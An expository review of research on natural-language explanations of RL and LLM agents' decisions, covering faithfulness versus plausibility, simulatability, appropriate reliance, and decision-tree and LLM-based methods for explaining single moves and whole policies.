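# Natural-Language Explanations of Agent Decisions: Trust and Reliability Where People, RL Agents and Language Models Interact

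## What an explanation of an agent's decision is supposed to do

In computer science, an agent is a system, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, that observes a situation and chooses actions in pursuit of a task. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into an action. The simplest vacuum cleaners have a short policy, which is to go straight until something touches the bumper and then turn. Most policies that interest researchers today are encoded in neural networks with millions or billions of numerical settings, and nobody can read the rule from those numbers.

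An RL agent learns its policy through reinforcement learning, which means trial and error with rewards. A home heating controller, for example, might spend a winter trying out boiler settings, with a reward for warm rooms and a penalty for fuel. Such a controller usually has no language, so people can't ask it about its past decisions. An LLM agent uses a large language model to make decisions, often over many steps and with tools. When someone asks it for a train ticket, for instance, it searches the timetable, compares fares and fills in the booking form. A setting is mixed when people, RL agents and LLM agents act together or depend on one another. In a hospital, nurses might share a corridor with a delivery robot that learned its routes from rewards, while an LLM agent decides which ward gets its supplies first.

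A natural-language explanation is a few ordinary sentences meant to show a third party why an agent made a decision. The third party may be a nurse, an engineer, another agent or a model that monitors the agent. Their needs differ, so an explanation that serves a developer well may be of no use to a nurse. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) separates debugging, where a developer wants to know why an agent did something before release or after an accident, from teaming, where people and agents use explanations to coordinate while they work.

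It also matters who writes the explanation. An external explanation comes from a separate system, such as a language model that reads the delivery robot's log and writes a line about it. A self-explanation comes from the model that made the decision, as when the booking assistant is asked afterwards why it chose the 9.15 and gives a reason. Reasoning text (or chain of thought) is what a language model writes before it answers or acts. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) sets out why the order matters. If the answer comes first, the explanation cannot have influenced it. Reasoning text can influence the answer, because the model produces its answer from the question and the text together, but a coherent chain of thought may still only justify an answer that the model would have given anyway.

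### The argument from explanation to trust

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a language model to explain agents' decisions. In *Translate Policy to Language*, they argue that such explanations matter because people share their surroundings with more and more agents of different kinds. A good explanation, in their account, gives a rationale that helps a third party recover the agent's policy and infer the decision from it. People who can do this understand what the agent is doing, can give it meaningful feedback and can intervene when necessary, which increases trust and reliability.

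One link here holds more or less by logic, because someone who knows the policy and sees what the agent sees can work out its decision, or the odds of each decision if the policy involves chance. The other links are empirical claims, and each could fail for a given agent and explainer. We need one experiment to test whether readers recover the policy from the text, and another to test whether they recover it early enough to step in and then step in at the right moments. Whether their trust comes to match the agent's actual reliability is a further question. The word "good" can obscure some of this, because the sentence about good explanations cannot be wrong if it is read as a definition, but whether any particular system produces such explanations remains open.

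A reader may infer an agent's decision correctly without having recovered its policy. In a human test on multiple-choice maths problems, Yang and colleagues found that readers of their explanations inferred 89.2% of the decisions, against 63.5% for the best competing method. The difference is large, even for a test with 45 readers who judged three samples each. But anyone who can follow a sound worked solution will arrive at the right option, whichever agent's decision it explains, and will learn little about where that agent tends to go wrong.

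### A delivery robot at a junction

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot turns left at a junction. Before the turn, an onlooker thought the robot was equally likely to be following either of two policies, "avoid crowds" or "take the shortest route". Today both policies lead to a left turn, so the turn doesn't help the onlooker tell which one the robot is following, and the odds stay at 50/50.

Now a sentence appears on the robot's screen: "The left corridor is empty." Say that a robot with the crowd-avoiding policy would display this sentence with probability 0.8 in this situation, and a robot with the shortest-route policy with probability 0.2. Bayes' rule tells the onlooker to multiply each policy's prior probability by the probability of what was observed under that policy:

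$$P(\text{policy} \mid \text{sentence, action}) \propto P(\text{policy}) \times P(\text{sentence} \mid \text{policy}) \times P(\text{action} \mid \text{policy})$$

For "avoid crowds" this gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, and for "take the shortest route" 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1. The onlooker should now be 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% confident that the robot avoids crowds, and can predict that it will turn right when the left corridor fills up.

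People do reason roughly like this. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, showed 120 people animations of a human and a robot fetching one of four coloured gems from a maze of locked doors. Half of the viewers also saw an instruction from the human to the robot, such as a request to unlock the blue door. At the start, viewers without the instruction gave the true gem a probability of 0.23, about chance, while viewers with it gave 0.51. By the end, the figures were 0.92 and 0.94. The instruction mainly helped viewers identify the goal earlier, which matters a lot to somebody who may have to intervene. A Bayesian model with the same structure as the calculation above matched the viewers' judgements closely (a correlation of 0.965). However, the researchers wrote every instruction to fit the plan that the team then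 carried out.

A sentence helps only if it is more likely under one policy than under another, and many accurate sentences don't meet that condition. For example, "The robot is turning left" adds nothing for someone who can already see the robot turning left. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) in effect tested this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four RL agents on the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. One hundred people then saw explanations of the agents' play and picked the goal from the list of four, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly.

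| Explanation shown | Goal identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Plain-language description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Heat map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

With the plain-language description, people did about as well as they would have by guessing, but they did not notice. On average they rated their understanding of it at 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the video, and only 20.8% of the 48 answers they marked "very confident" were right. The descriptions gave an action but no reason for it, so these results don't show that language is a poor way to explain decisions. They are evidence against judging an explanation by asking readers whether it helped them, which is still common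 practice. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining RL agents, of which only 16 included a user study. Gyevnar and Towers complain that the studies with users mostly collect subjective ratings like these.

Now suppose the screen at the junction shows "The left corridor is empty" whenever the robot turns left into an empty corridor, whichever policy is running. Perhaps a separate language model writes the line from the camera image, without access to the policy. The sentence is still true and still sounds like a reason, but it is now equally likely under the two policies, so the correct answer is 50/50 again. The onlooker doesn't know that anything has changed, keeps using the old probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and is 80% confident while being right half the time.

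The damage can be measured by subtracting the probability that the onlooker gives to the true policy from 1 and squaring the result, so that lower is better. The score is 0.25 without any sentence. It averages 0.16 with the informative sentence and 0.34 with the sentence that appears regardless, which is worse than having no sentence at all. That sentence may also lead the onlooker to stop watching the robot, because they are now 80% sure instead of 50/50. The reader can't detect the problem from the wording, because 0.8 and 0.2 describe how the sentence came about, which the reader cannot see.

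### Convincing, predictive, faithful

The robot's line is plausible in both versions of the story. In the standard vocabulary, plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give both definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language-processing models. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in such a situation.

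Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. They rule out users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness too. They imagine a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed reasons for its output, choosing random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on.

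Simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps a reader predict what the agent will do, sits between the two. It comes closest to what the argument from explanation to trust needs, since a third party who wants to step in has to predict the next decision. Researchers disagree about how well it indicates faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) repeats the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, with people or language models doing the predicting. But a delivery robot might turn left at noon because its policy responds to the clock, at a time when the lunch queue happens to block the right-hand corridor. The explanation "It avoids crowds" would predict its turns every working day but be false about the mechanism. The error would appear on a public holiday, or in a deliberate trial with the queue removed. Such a changed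 version of the situation is called a counterfactual, and much of the testing in this field consists of constructing good ones.

High prediction scores can also mislead because readers bring their own knowledge. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models as the readers and asked them to predict how a text classifier would label new passages. The classifier got half of the passages wrong, so a reader that always gave the right label would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the category names, with no explanations or examples, the readers scored above 0.7 on several datasets, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed little. Simulatability is therefore meaningful only as the difference between a reader's accuracy with the explanation and without it.

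Recent results on this measure conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that language models' explanations of their own decisions help other models predict them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no gain from ordinary models' self-explanations with any of five predictor models. It suggests that the results differ because the favourable one came from classifying tabular data, while its own tests covered odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts. If so, this weakens the argument, because third parties most want explanations of odd behaviour and mistakes.

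Faithfulness is hard to measure. Sun notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. In her experiments, training a model to do better on one test did not reliably improve its results on others. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so must depart from the model somewhere. For the hospital robot, the practical question would be whether the explanation departs from the model at junctions that matter.

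### Trust and appropriate reliance

An explanation should aim for appropriate reliance, which means that a person follows the agent when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Trust is a poorer goal. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and someone may have to rely on a system they trust little. Over-reliance means accepting the agent's mistakes, and under-reliance means rejecting its good advice. A person who agrees with everything an agent proposes will look sensible as long as the agent is usually right, so 20 of the 22 studies in the review had participants decide alone before they saw the advice and could change their minds.

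Explanations do not automatically help with this. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions together with a language model's answers, some right and some wrong, with or without an explanation. When the model was right, an explanation raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2%. When it was wrong, an explanation lowered their accuracy from 21.8% to 17.2%. The explanations gave supporting details for why an answer was correct and were not meant to describe how the model reached it. Yet in a smaller preliminary study by the same researchers, nine of 16 participants took ChatGPT's responses as an at least partly accurate account of how it reached its answers.

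By these figures, the explanations would help on balance for any model that is right more than about 30% of the time, since they add 11 points when the model is right and subtract 4.6 when it is wrong. This threshold is only rough, because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. A net gain may be enough for a tool whose users only want more right answers. But the argument for explaining agents is that a third party will step in when the agent errs, and that is where the explanations did harm. They also made people less curious. Participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time after a wrong answer without an explanation, but only 27.6% of the time after a wrong answer with one.

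## Search-and-rescue agents explained from their observed behaviour

A robot without language needs a separate way to put its decisions into words. Early systems used templates, which are fixed sentences with blanks, such as "I turn left when ___". In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system that describes a robot's policy and answers its co-workers' questions about it. They applied it to controllers written as conditional code and to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. The content of such sentences comes from the controller, but they can only take forms that a programmer foresaw.

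Other researchers wanted explanations that sound human. *Rationalization* (2017) introduced the idea of explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues collected explanations from 60 people playing *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The game paused for ten seconds after each move while the player said aloud why they had made it. The researchers used more than 2,000 of these explanations to train a neural network to give a reason for a move in a given game position, for example that the path ahead was clear.

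In a study with 128 people, participants rated the network's explanations above randomly chosen human ones but below the best human ones. Another 65 people compared two versions of the network. Most preferred the one that took in the whole board, and 46 of 63 wanted explanations of that kind from a robot that had just made a mistake. One participant hoped to "fix a problem within that reasoning". But the explanations gave no such reasoning to fix, because human players had made the moves in the videos and the network received only the position and the move. Two agents with different policies would get the same explanation for the same move in the same position, just as the hospital robot's screen shows "The left corridor is empty" whichever policy is running. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations need not reveal how an agent decided.

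### A tree that imitates the agent

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, try to produce fluent explanations that still depend on the agent's policy. Their main test is a simulated disaster rescue in which two agents, an engineer that can clear rubble and a medic that can rescue victims, move through a grid of 20 rooms. Rubble may hide a victim, and the agents learn what is in a room only when one of them enters it. Under the "search" policy, they explore every room before they clear rubble or rescue anyone. Under the "rescue" policy, they deal with rubble and victims as they find them, and under the "fixed" policy, they follow a set route and ignore both. The researchers wrote these policies by hand so that they would know the true reason for every move. None of the three is a neural network trained on rewards, although the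 method is wanted mainly for explaining such networks.

The explainer first trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions about the situation, such as "Is there rubble in room (2, 2)?", that leads to an action. It serves as a surrogate model, a simple, readable stand-in for a complex policy. To explain a move, the explainer looks up which answers in the tree led to it and gives them to an LLM to put into words.

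The obvious way to train the tree is to record the agent for a while and fit the tree to the recordings. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this can go badly. Once the imitator makes a mistake, it may be in a situation that the agent would never have got into. The recordings contain nothing like it, so the imitator makes further mistakes. If it errs with probability ε per move in the situations that the agent usually meets, then over T moves

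$$J(\text{imitator}) \leq J(\text{agent}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost and each move costs at most 1. Roughly speaking, one factor of T counts the moves at which things can first go wrong, and the other counts the later moves that this can spoil. With 20 moves and an error rate of 1%, the bound on the extra cost is 4. Without compounding it would be 0.2.

Their remedy is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

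1. Let the agent act, and record each situation together with the agent's action.
2. Fit an imitator to the recordings.
3. Let the imitator act, and for each situation it reaches, ask the agent's policy for the action it would take there.
4. Add these answers to the recordings, fit a new imitator to everything, and go back to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the method keeps the imitator that does best on separate test data. Because the recordings now include situations caused by the imitator's own mistakes, Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost grows only in proportion to T, if the agent can recover from any single mistake within a few moves.

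The proof doesn't cover decision trees, however, because it needs a convex loss function. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) points out that the loss for decision trees is not convex. That paper's algorithm, VIPER, therefore uses a heuristic version of the same loop and adds the agent's estimates of how good each action is. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), VIPER produces much smaller trees than DAgger, which should also make explanations shorter.

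A tree is not guaranteed to imitate its agent accurately, so Zhang and colleagues measured how often the two agreed over 5,000 simulated missions. The trees chose the same action as the agent 100% of the time under the fixed policy and 83% to 96% of the time under the other two. The lowest figure was for the engineer under the search policy. On two other tasks, the trees agreed with the agent 78% of the time in a Pac-Man game and 75% in a small navigation puzzle.

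Step 3 also limits where the method can be used. DAgger needs to know what the agent would do in situations that the tree reaches, so it requires a working copy of the agent and a simulator or some other safe place to run the tree. Logs of the agent's past behaviour alone would not be enough, although Zhang and colleagues describe the method as needing only observations of what the agent sees and does.

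### From a list of conditions to a reason

Zhang and colleagues print a list of 32 conditions for a case where an engineer moves east to room (1, 2). Most are of little interest, such as the medic not being in room (2, 4). Only two show rubble, in rooms (3, 4) and (2, 2). A human expert who had not been told the engineer's policy used this list to explain that the engineer seems to be looking mainly for rubble and may be moving east to reach room (2, 2) and clear it.

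The LLM gets a description of the game, three worked examples like this one, and then a new list and move to explain. The tree contains only conditions and actions, so the LLM has to infer the purpose, as the expert did, from which conditions are checked. If the only conditions checked for a move east are whether rooms have been explored, the engineer is probably exploring, even with rubble in view.

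This matters most when the move itself is uninformative. Suppose the engineer is in room (1, 0) and moves east. The engineer could be heading for an unexplored room under the search policy or for some rubble under the rescue policy, and the two policies will not differ until the next move. As with the delivery robot that turned left, an onlooker can't tell the reason from the move alone.

Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the LLM's input: the list from the tree, a sample of situations with the agent's action in each, and the current situation alone. In each version, GPT-4 explained the current move and then predicted the next one from its own explanation. An expert judged the results, usually 20 per condition.

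| Policy and situation | List from the tree | Sample of past actions | Current situation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, ambiguous move | 90% / 90% | 0% / 5% | 0% / 30% |
| Rescue, ambiguous move | 90% / 85% | 60% / 80% | 70% / 80% |
| Rescue, goal reached with this move | 100% / 40% | 75% / 75% | 90% / 65% |
| Fixed route | 80% / 40% | 5% / 65% | 0% / 35% |

*First figure: explanations that named the agent's strategy correctly. Second figure: next moves predicted correctly.*

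In the ambiguous cases under the search policy, the list from the tree led to the right strategy in 18 of 20 explanations, and the sample of past actions in none. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 assuming that any agent in a rescue mission will rescue, which makes the other two methods seem accurate when the agent has the rescue policy and fail when it doesn't. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, found that people often made the same assumption, so a mistaken explanation of this sort would tend to confirm what the reader already believed.

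I would not put the whole gap down to the tree, though.

The three printed search-and-rescue prompts also differ in that only the one used with the tree warns GPT-4 that the agent may not be making optimal decisions. Because of memory limits, the first version of the work, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), could fit only five examples of past actions into the prompt, and these may not include one where the engineer walks past rubble.

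The models that Zhang and colleagues used to generate explanations are also old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling. The GPT-4 figures in the table already appear in the 2023 version of the paper. A current model could read thousands of past actions at once and might well notice that the engineer never stops for rubble, so the 0% is not a reliable estimate of what LLMs can do now. But the ambiguity would remain for any model that receives only the current situation, because that input is consistent with both policies.

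Even the good explanations were vague about the destination. In the ambiguous search cases, only 35% of the tree-based explanations identified the room the engineer was heading for. A reader can predict one step east from "It is exploring", but a human teammate who wants to search a different room needs to know where the engineer is going.

The 40% in the table has another cause. In those cases the agent reaches its goal with the current move, such as by stepping into the room with the rubble. GPT-4 explained all 20 of these moves correctly from the tree but predicted only eight of the next moves, fewer than it did without the tree. The list contains the conditions that affect the current move, but once that move achieves its goal, the next one depends on things that aren't in the list. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the full current situation to the prompt. A summary of the whole policy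 might also help.

The pattern was reversed for the fixed route. Given the sample of past actions, GPT-4 predicted 65% of the next moves but named the strategy correctly only 5% of the time. It identified the agent's north-south movement but not that the agent was ignoring its surroundings. So correct reasons and good predictions don't always occur together.

### What people predicted and what they preferred

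Zhang and colleagues also tested their explanations on 29 people, mainly university students. Participants watched an animation of an agent without knowing its policy, and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything they thought was false, and predicted again. The explanation came from the tree and the LLM, from the LLM with a sample of past actions, from a template that listed the tree's conditions, or from a human expert.

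The results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct prediction are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, so 40% correct means odds of 0.67. An odds ratio of 14 would raise those odds to about 9.4, or 90% correct. According to the main text, the odds with the tree-based explanations were 14.15 times those with explanations based on past actions, 18.14 times those with templates, and 4.01 times those with no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, as the reported standard errors give 95% intervals of about 6 to 33, 5 to 61, and 1.5 to 11, respectively.

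If these labels are right, explanations based on past actions did worse than no explanation, with about 0.28 times the odds (4.01 divided by 14.15), and templates did worse still. But the paper's appendix attaches the same three numbers to different comparisons, with 14.15 for no explanation, 18.14 for past actions and 4.01 for templates. On that reading, explanations based on past actions did slightly worse than no explanation, at 0.78 times the odds, while templates did much better.

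The appendix seems more likely to be correct. Participants made a prediction without an explanation before each prediction with one, so the comparison with no explanation uses the most data and should have the smallest standard error. The 14.15 figure has the smallest standard error. Either way, the tree-based explanations helped, and there is no sign that the ones based on past actions did. The instructions may have made bad explanations look especially harmful, since they told participants to predict the next move from the explanation, which left anyone who doubted it less free to ignore it than a real operator would be.

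Prediction accuracy did not differ significantly between the expert's explanations and the LLM's tree-based ones, but this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The test used only the 16 pairs of answers in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not. Its p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and a split of 12 to 4 would not have been significant either.

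In a separate task, participants saw two explanations side by side, along with the agent's later moves, and said which was more helpful. They preferred the expert's explanations to the tree-based ones, and the tree-based ones to templates. They had no significant preference between the tree-based explanations and those based on past actions, although the tree-based ones had helped them predict far better. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway because it could have been valid for another policy. In the 2023 study, by contrast, the 40 participants preferred the tree-based explanations to those based on past actions, and did not prefer the expert's explanations to either study's main method.

 

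Readers were also poor at spotting hallucinations, meaning statements that the facts available to the LLM do not support. When GPT-4 had the tree, up to 15% of its explanations contained a hallucination, depending on the situation, compared with 12% to 60% when it had only the current situation. Whether participants marked a statement as false was not significantly related to whether it was false. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, but their data are too thin to show this firmly. The interval around the odds ratio of 1.62 runs from about 0.3 to 10, so readers could still be quite good at detecting them. Even so, preventing false statements, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, is safer than counting on readers to catch them.

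### Whether a useful explanation is enough

An obvious objection to the method is that the tree may choose the same actions as the agent for different reasons, and the LLM then attributes the tree's reasons to the agent. Zhang and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees a match. They reply that an explanation "only needs to be faithful enough to be useful", and compare it to the rough ideas that people form about what other people, pets or robots are up to. Those ideas help us plan even though they are often wrong about the mechanism.

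"It is exploring" correctly tells a teammate whether the engineer in room (1, 0) will stop for rubble, however the engineer's policy works internally. Because the policies were hand-written, the explanations could also be checked against the true strategy, which they named 90% of the time in the ambiguous cases. But a tree of yes/no questions can easily express a rule like "explore every room first". A neural network might combine hundreds of small influences, and no one could look up the true reason afterwards.

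Usefulness also depends on when an explanation is available. The system gives no explanation when the tree and the agent choose different actions, because the tree's path would lead to a move the agent didn't make. That is sensible, but it leaves about 17% of moves unexplained for the engineer with the search policy. The accuracy and helpfulness scores exclude these moves, some of which may be the odd ones that an operator most wants explained.

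A developer who wants to repair the agent has a greater need to know its real reasons. A decision tree may match the engineer agent's moves without capturing the reasons for them, just as "It avoids crowds" matched the turns of a delivery robot that in fact chose them by the time of day. A developer who trusts such a tree will change the wrong thing.

The wording of the explanations hides this uncertainty. In the first version of their work, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the agent "may" have reasoned with the rules in the list, because the tree is only an approximation. In their prompt to GPT-4, they dropped this caution and wrote that the agent itself chose to look at these features. When a user in a sample conversation asks why the medic did not consider a victim in room (2, 2), GPT-4 answers that the victim is missing from the list, which would indicate that the rescue was not among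 the medic's criteria, and that this could be a flaw in its decision-making. But the list shows only that the tree reached its answer without checking that room, and a neural network could have taken the victim into account and still moved away.

If explanations are judged by their usefulness, they need to be tested on the questions users will ask, including questions about unusual situations. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) proposes a way to do this without human judges. Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability of an outcome under a given policy, such as the medic reaching a victim in time, and a tester can compare the explainer's answer with that result. This requires a complete mathematical model of the environment, which researchers can write for a grid of rooms but not for a collapsed building. In *Do LLMs Explain or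 Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues examine how far the prompt, the choice of LLM and the description of the environment affect explanations of RL agents' failures.

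## Describing a whole policy instead of a single move

Suppose the hospital is choosing between two delivery robots, each with a log of thousands of lines like "The left corridor is empty", giving a reason for every turn. Even if every line is faithful, the buyer would struggle to tell how far each robot will go out of its way to avoid a crowd, or what it tends to get wrong. A nurse who meets the robot at a junction may only need the reason for one turn, but someone choosing or approving an agent needs to know its general strategy, because they are deciding about situations that haven't happened yet.

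This is more pressing for RL agents because, as Towers and colleagues point out, training optimises their total reward over an episode rather than the next action as such. A step away from a locked door may be a mistake or the start of a trip to fetch the key. An explanation of a single step, like the decision-tree explanations of the rescue agents, may not show which it is.

### From recorded episodes to a summary

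Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, built SySLLM, a system that uses an LLM to describe an agent's whole policy. They tested it mainly in MiniGrid, a collection of small puzzle worlds made of square tiles. In one of these, called Unlock, the agent has 70 steps to find a key and open a door. The researchers trained one agent with a wide view and one that sees only a 3×3 patch of tiles, and added a third that moves at random. SySLLM works as follows:

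1. Let the agent play, for 50 episodes in MiniGrid.
2. Use a hand-written program to turn each step into text, such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left" and "move forward". Store this with the episode number and the reward so far.
3. Give the whole log to GPT-4 Turbo with a description of the game, and ask for recurring patterns, inconsistencies and measures of efficiency.
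4. If the log is too long, summarise it in parts and then summarise the summaries.
5. Generate several candidate summaries and keep one.

In the last step, another model turns each candidate summary into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. SySLLM averages the points, ranks the candidates by their distance from the average and keeps the middle one, which would be the fifth closest out of ten. The idea is that summaries near the average are general and those far from it are more specific. But this step never compares a candidate with the log, so an error that most candidates share will probably survive.

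### What the experts checked

Six graduate students who work on RL served as experts, three for each agent. Each watched a two-minute video of their agent and wrote a summary, following much the same instructions as the LLM. The researchers split the summaries into single claims. They measured missing insights by recall, the share of an expert's claims that SySLLM's summary also contained, and hallucinations by precision, the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts accepted. A partial match counted as half.

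Precision and recall both averaged 84% across eight agents. Recall was lowest, at 69%, for the wide-view agent in Unlock, where one expert found only half of their own points in the summary. Admoni and colleagues conclude that hallucination was minimal, but at 84% precision, about one claim in six was unsupported. The experts could also check the claims against only two minutes of play, and it is easy to accept a plausible claim about an agent looking for a key.

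The 2025 version of *From Actions to Words* prints a full summary of the wide-view agent, which shows problems that can go unnoticed. The summary refers to 70 episodes, although the log contained 50. The LLM may have taken the number from the 70-step limit in its prompt. The summary also attributes the agent's decisions to "its immediate field of vision" and recommends a wider one. The summary of the short-sighted agent uses the same phrase. It may be true of both agents, since even the wide-view agent might not see the whole grid, but then it doesn't help a buyer tell them apart.

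The summary also omits failures. In the researchers' tests, the wide-view agent failed to open the door in 7% of episodes. At that rate, 50 episodes would include three or four failures, which someone approving the agent would want to know about.

Admoni and colleagues also support some claims with performance statistics. For example, they cite the wide-view agent's 93% success rate and short episodes as evidence that it turns towards the nearest key or door. But an agent could succeed just as often with a different strategy. Counting how often the wide-view agent turned towards the nearest object would be a much better check, and the log contains the data needed to do this.

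### Preferring a summary and using it

The researchers next compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an established method that makes a video from short clips of an agent's most important moments. It measures the importance of a situation s as

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where Q(s, a) is the future reward that the agent expects after action a. The clips therefore show varied situations in which the worst move would cost much more than the best one.

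They recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 192. Participants watched an agent for two minutes, then rated both kinds of summary. The text summary scored higher on all eight scales, including clarity and accuracy, and 75.5% of participants thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

In a second task, each participant saw summaries of the three Unlock agents as either text or clips. For each agent, they picked which of three 20-second videos showed the agent in the summary. Both groups did better than chance. Admoni and colleagues write that readers of the text performed "equally well or better", but none of the differences between the groups was significant. The odds ratios for the three agents were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39. Since these fall on both sides of 1, viewers of the clips must have done better with at least one agent. With the short-sighted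 agent, readers of the text were significantly more confident than viewers of the clips, but not significantly more accurate.

Identification is a stronger test than preference because it has a right answer. To pick the right video, a reader needs a description that fits this agent better than the other two, but a reader can like a summary that would fit any of them or is partly invented. One participant had noticed the agent turning at random corners and wrote that "The summary explains why." But SySLLM had only a log of what the agent saw and did, so any reason it gave was a guess. Another participant believed they had seen "code that the agent is using" in the text, although the trained agents were neural networks with no such code.

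*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports a similar gap in an experiment on choosing the best age to claim US Social Security. Participants received either useful explanations, empty ones or none. Those with useful explanations understood the problem significantly better than the others, but people rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying. This is why Gyevnar and Towers want researchers to measure "actionability", an explanation's ability to change what people do.

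The identification task was still easier than the hospital's choice, because one of the three agents moved at random and few buyers would need an explanation to reject it. Agents with overlapping strategies are harder to tell apart. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, people who saw the training videos correctly identified the agent that pursued energy pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time. But when shown the dot-eating agent, they mistook it for the energy-pill agent about as often as they identified it correctly.

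### Asking "what if"

A buyer who has read a summary will probably have questions. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets users ask a system of five cooperating LLMs about an RL agent. In the paper's example, the agent runs two pumps to keep the water in a set of connected tanks at the right levels. One LLM reads the question and chooses a tool, and another explains the tool's output. The tools can show which measurements influenced an action, what the expected rewards are, or what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently.

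These "what if" questions can be about a single action, a style of behaviour or a whole policy. If a user asks for more conservative behaviour, the system calculates each new pump voltage as

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t^{\text{agent}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

with α between 0 and 1. If the pump is at 2 volts, the agent wants 6 and α is 0.3, the voltage rises only to 3.2. If the user asks why the plant doesn't use a simple on-off controller, one LLM writes that controller as a program, another checks that the program does what the user asked, and a third suggests repairs if it doesn't. The program then replaces the agent in a simulator. This is the main strength of the design, because the consequences come from a simulation and the LLM only has to describe them.

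GPT-4.1 chose the right kind of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions, but that score doesn't measure whether the explanations were right or whether anyone understood them. The researchers judged a few explanations themselves and did not run a user study. They also limit TalkToAgent to explaining particular decisions and leave whole policies to future work. In their example, the on-off controller takes over for only 200 of the simulation's 8,000 seconds, or ten decisions, and a buyer would want to see it run for much longer.

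### Sentences that can run as a controller

Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, produce explanations of a whole policy that they can test by running them. One of their agents adjusts the tilt of mobile-phone antennas in a simulated network. A user might ask when it will tilt an antenna up. The LLM's only role is to translate this question into a database query. An algorithm then takes the recorded situations in which the agent tilted an antenna up, replaces the numbers with levels such as "low" and "high", and groups similar situations together. For each group, it lists the conditions that hold in all the frequent cases, and a template turns the list into a sentence. The researchers also tried three LLMs instead of the template, but the LLMs left out some of the information.

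Because the sentences have a fixed form, Terra and colleagues can turn them back into rules. If the same condition occurs with several actions, the rules favour the action the agent took most often under that condition. The researchers then check how often the rules match the agent's recorded actions, and let the rules control the system in the agent's place.

The results depended on the task. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb a hill, the best rules chose the agent's action more than 90% of the time and completed some episodes. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the simplest rules agreed with the agent about 74% of the time and performed badly. A few wrong moves at critical moments are enough to drop the pole. With the antennas, the rules came close to the agent's performance:

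| Controller | Same action as the agent | Total reward over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The RL agent | – | 11.08 |
| Rules with two levels, adjusted to reduce conflicts | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Rules from Hayes and Shah's earlier method | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| Rules with six levels, adjusted for agreement | 80.2% | 10.10 |

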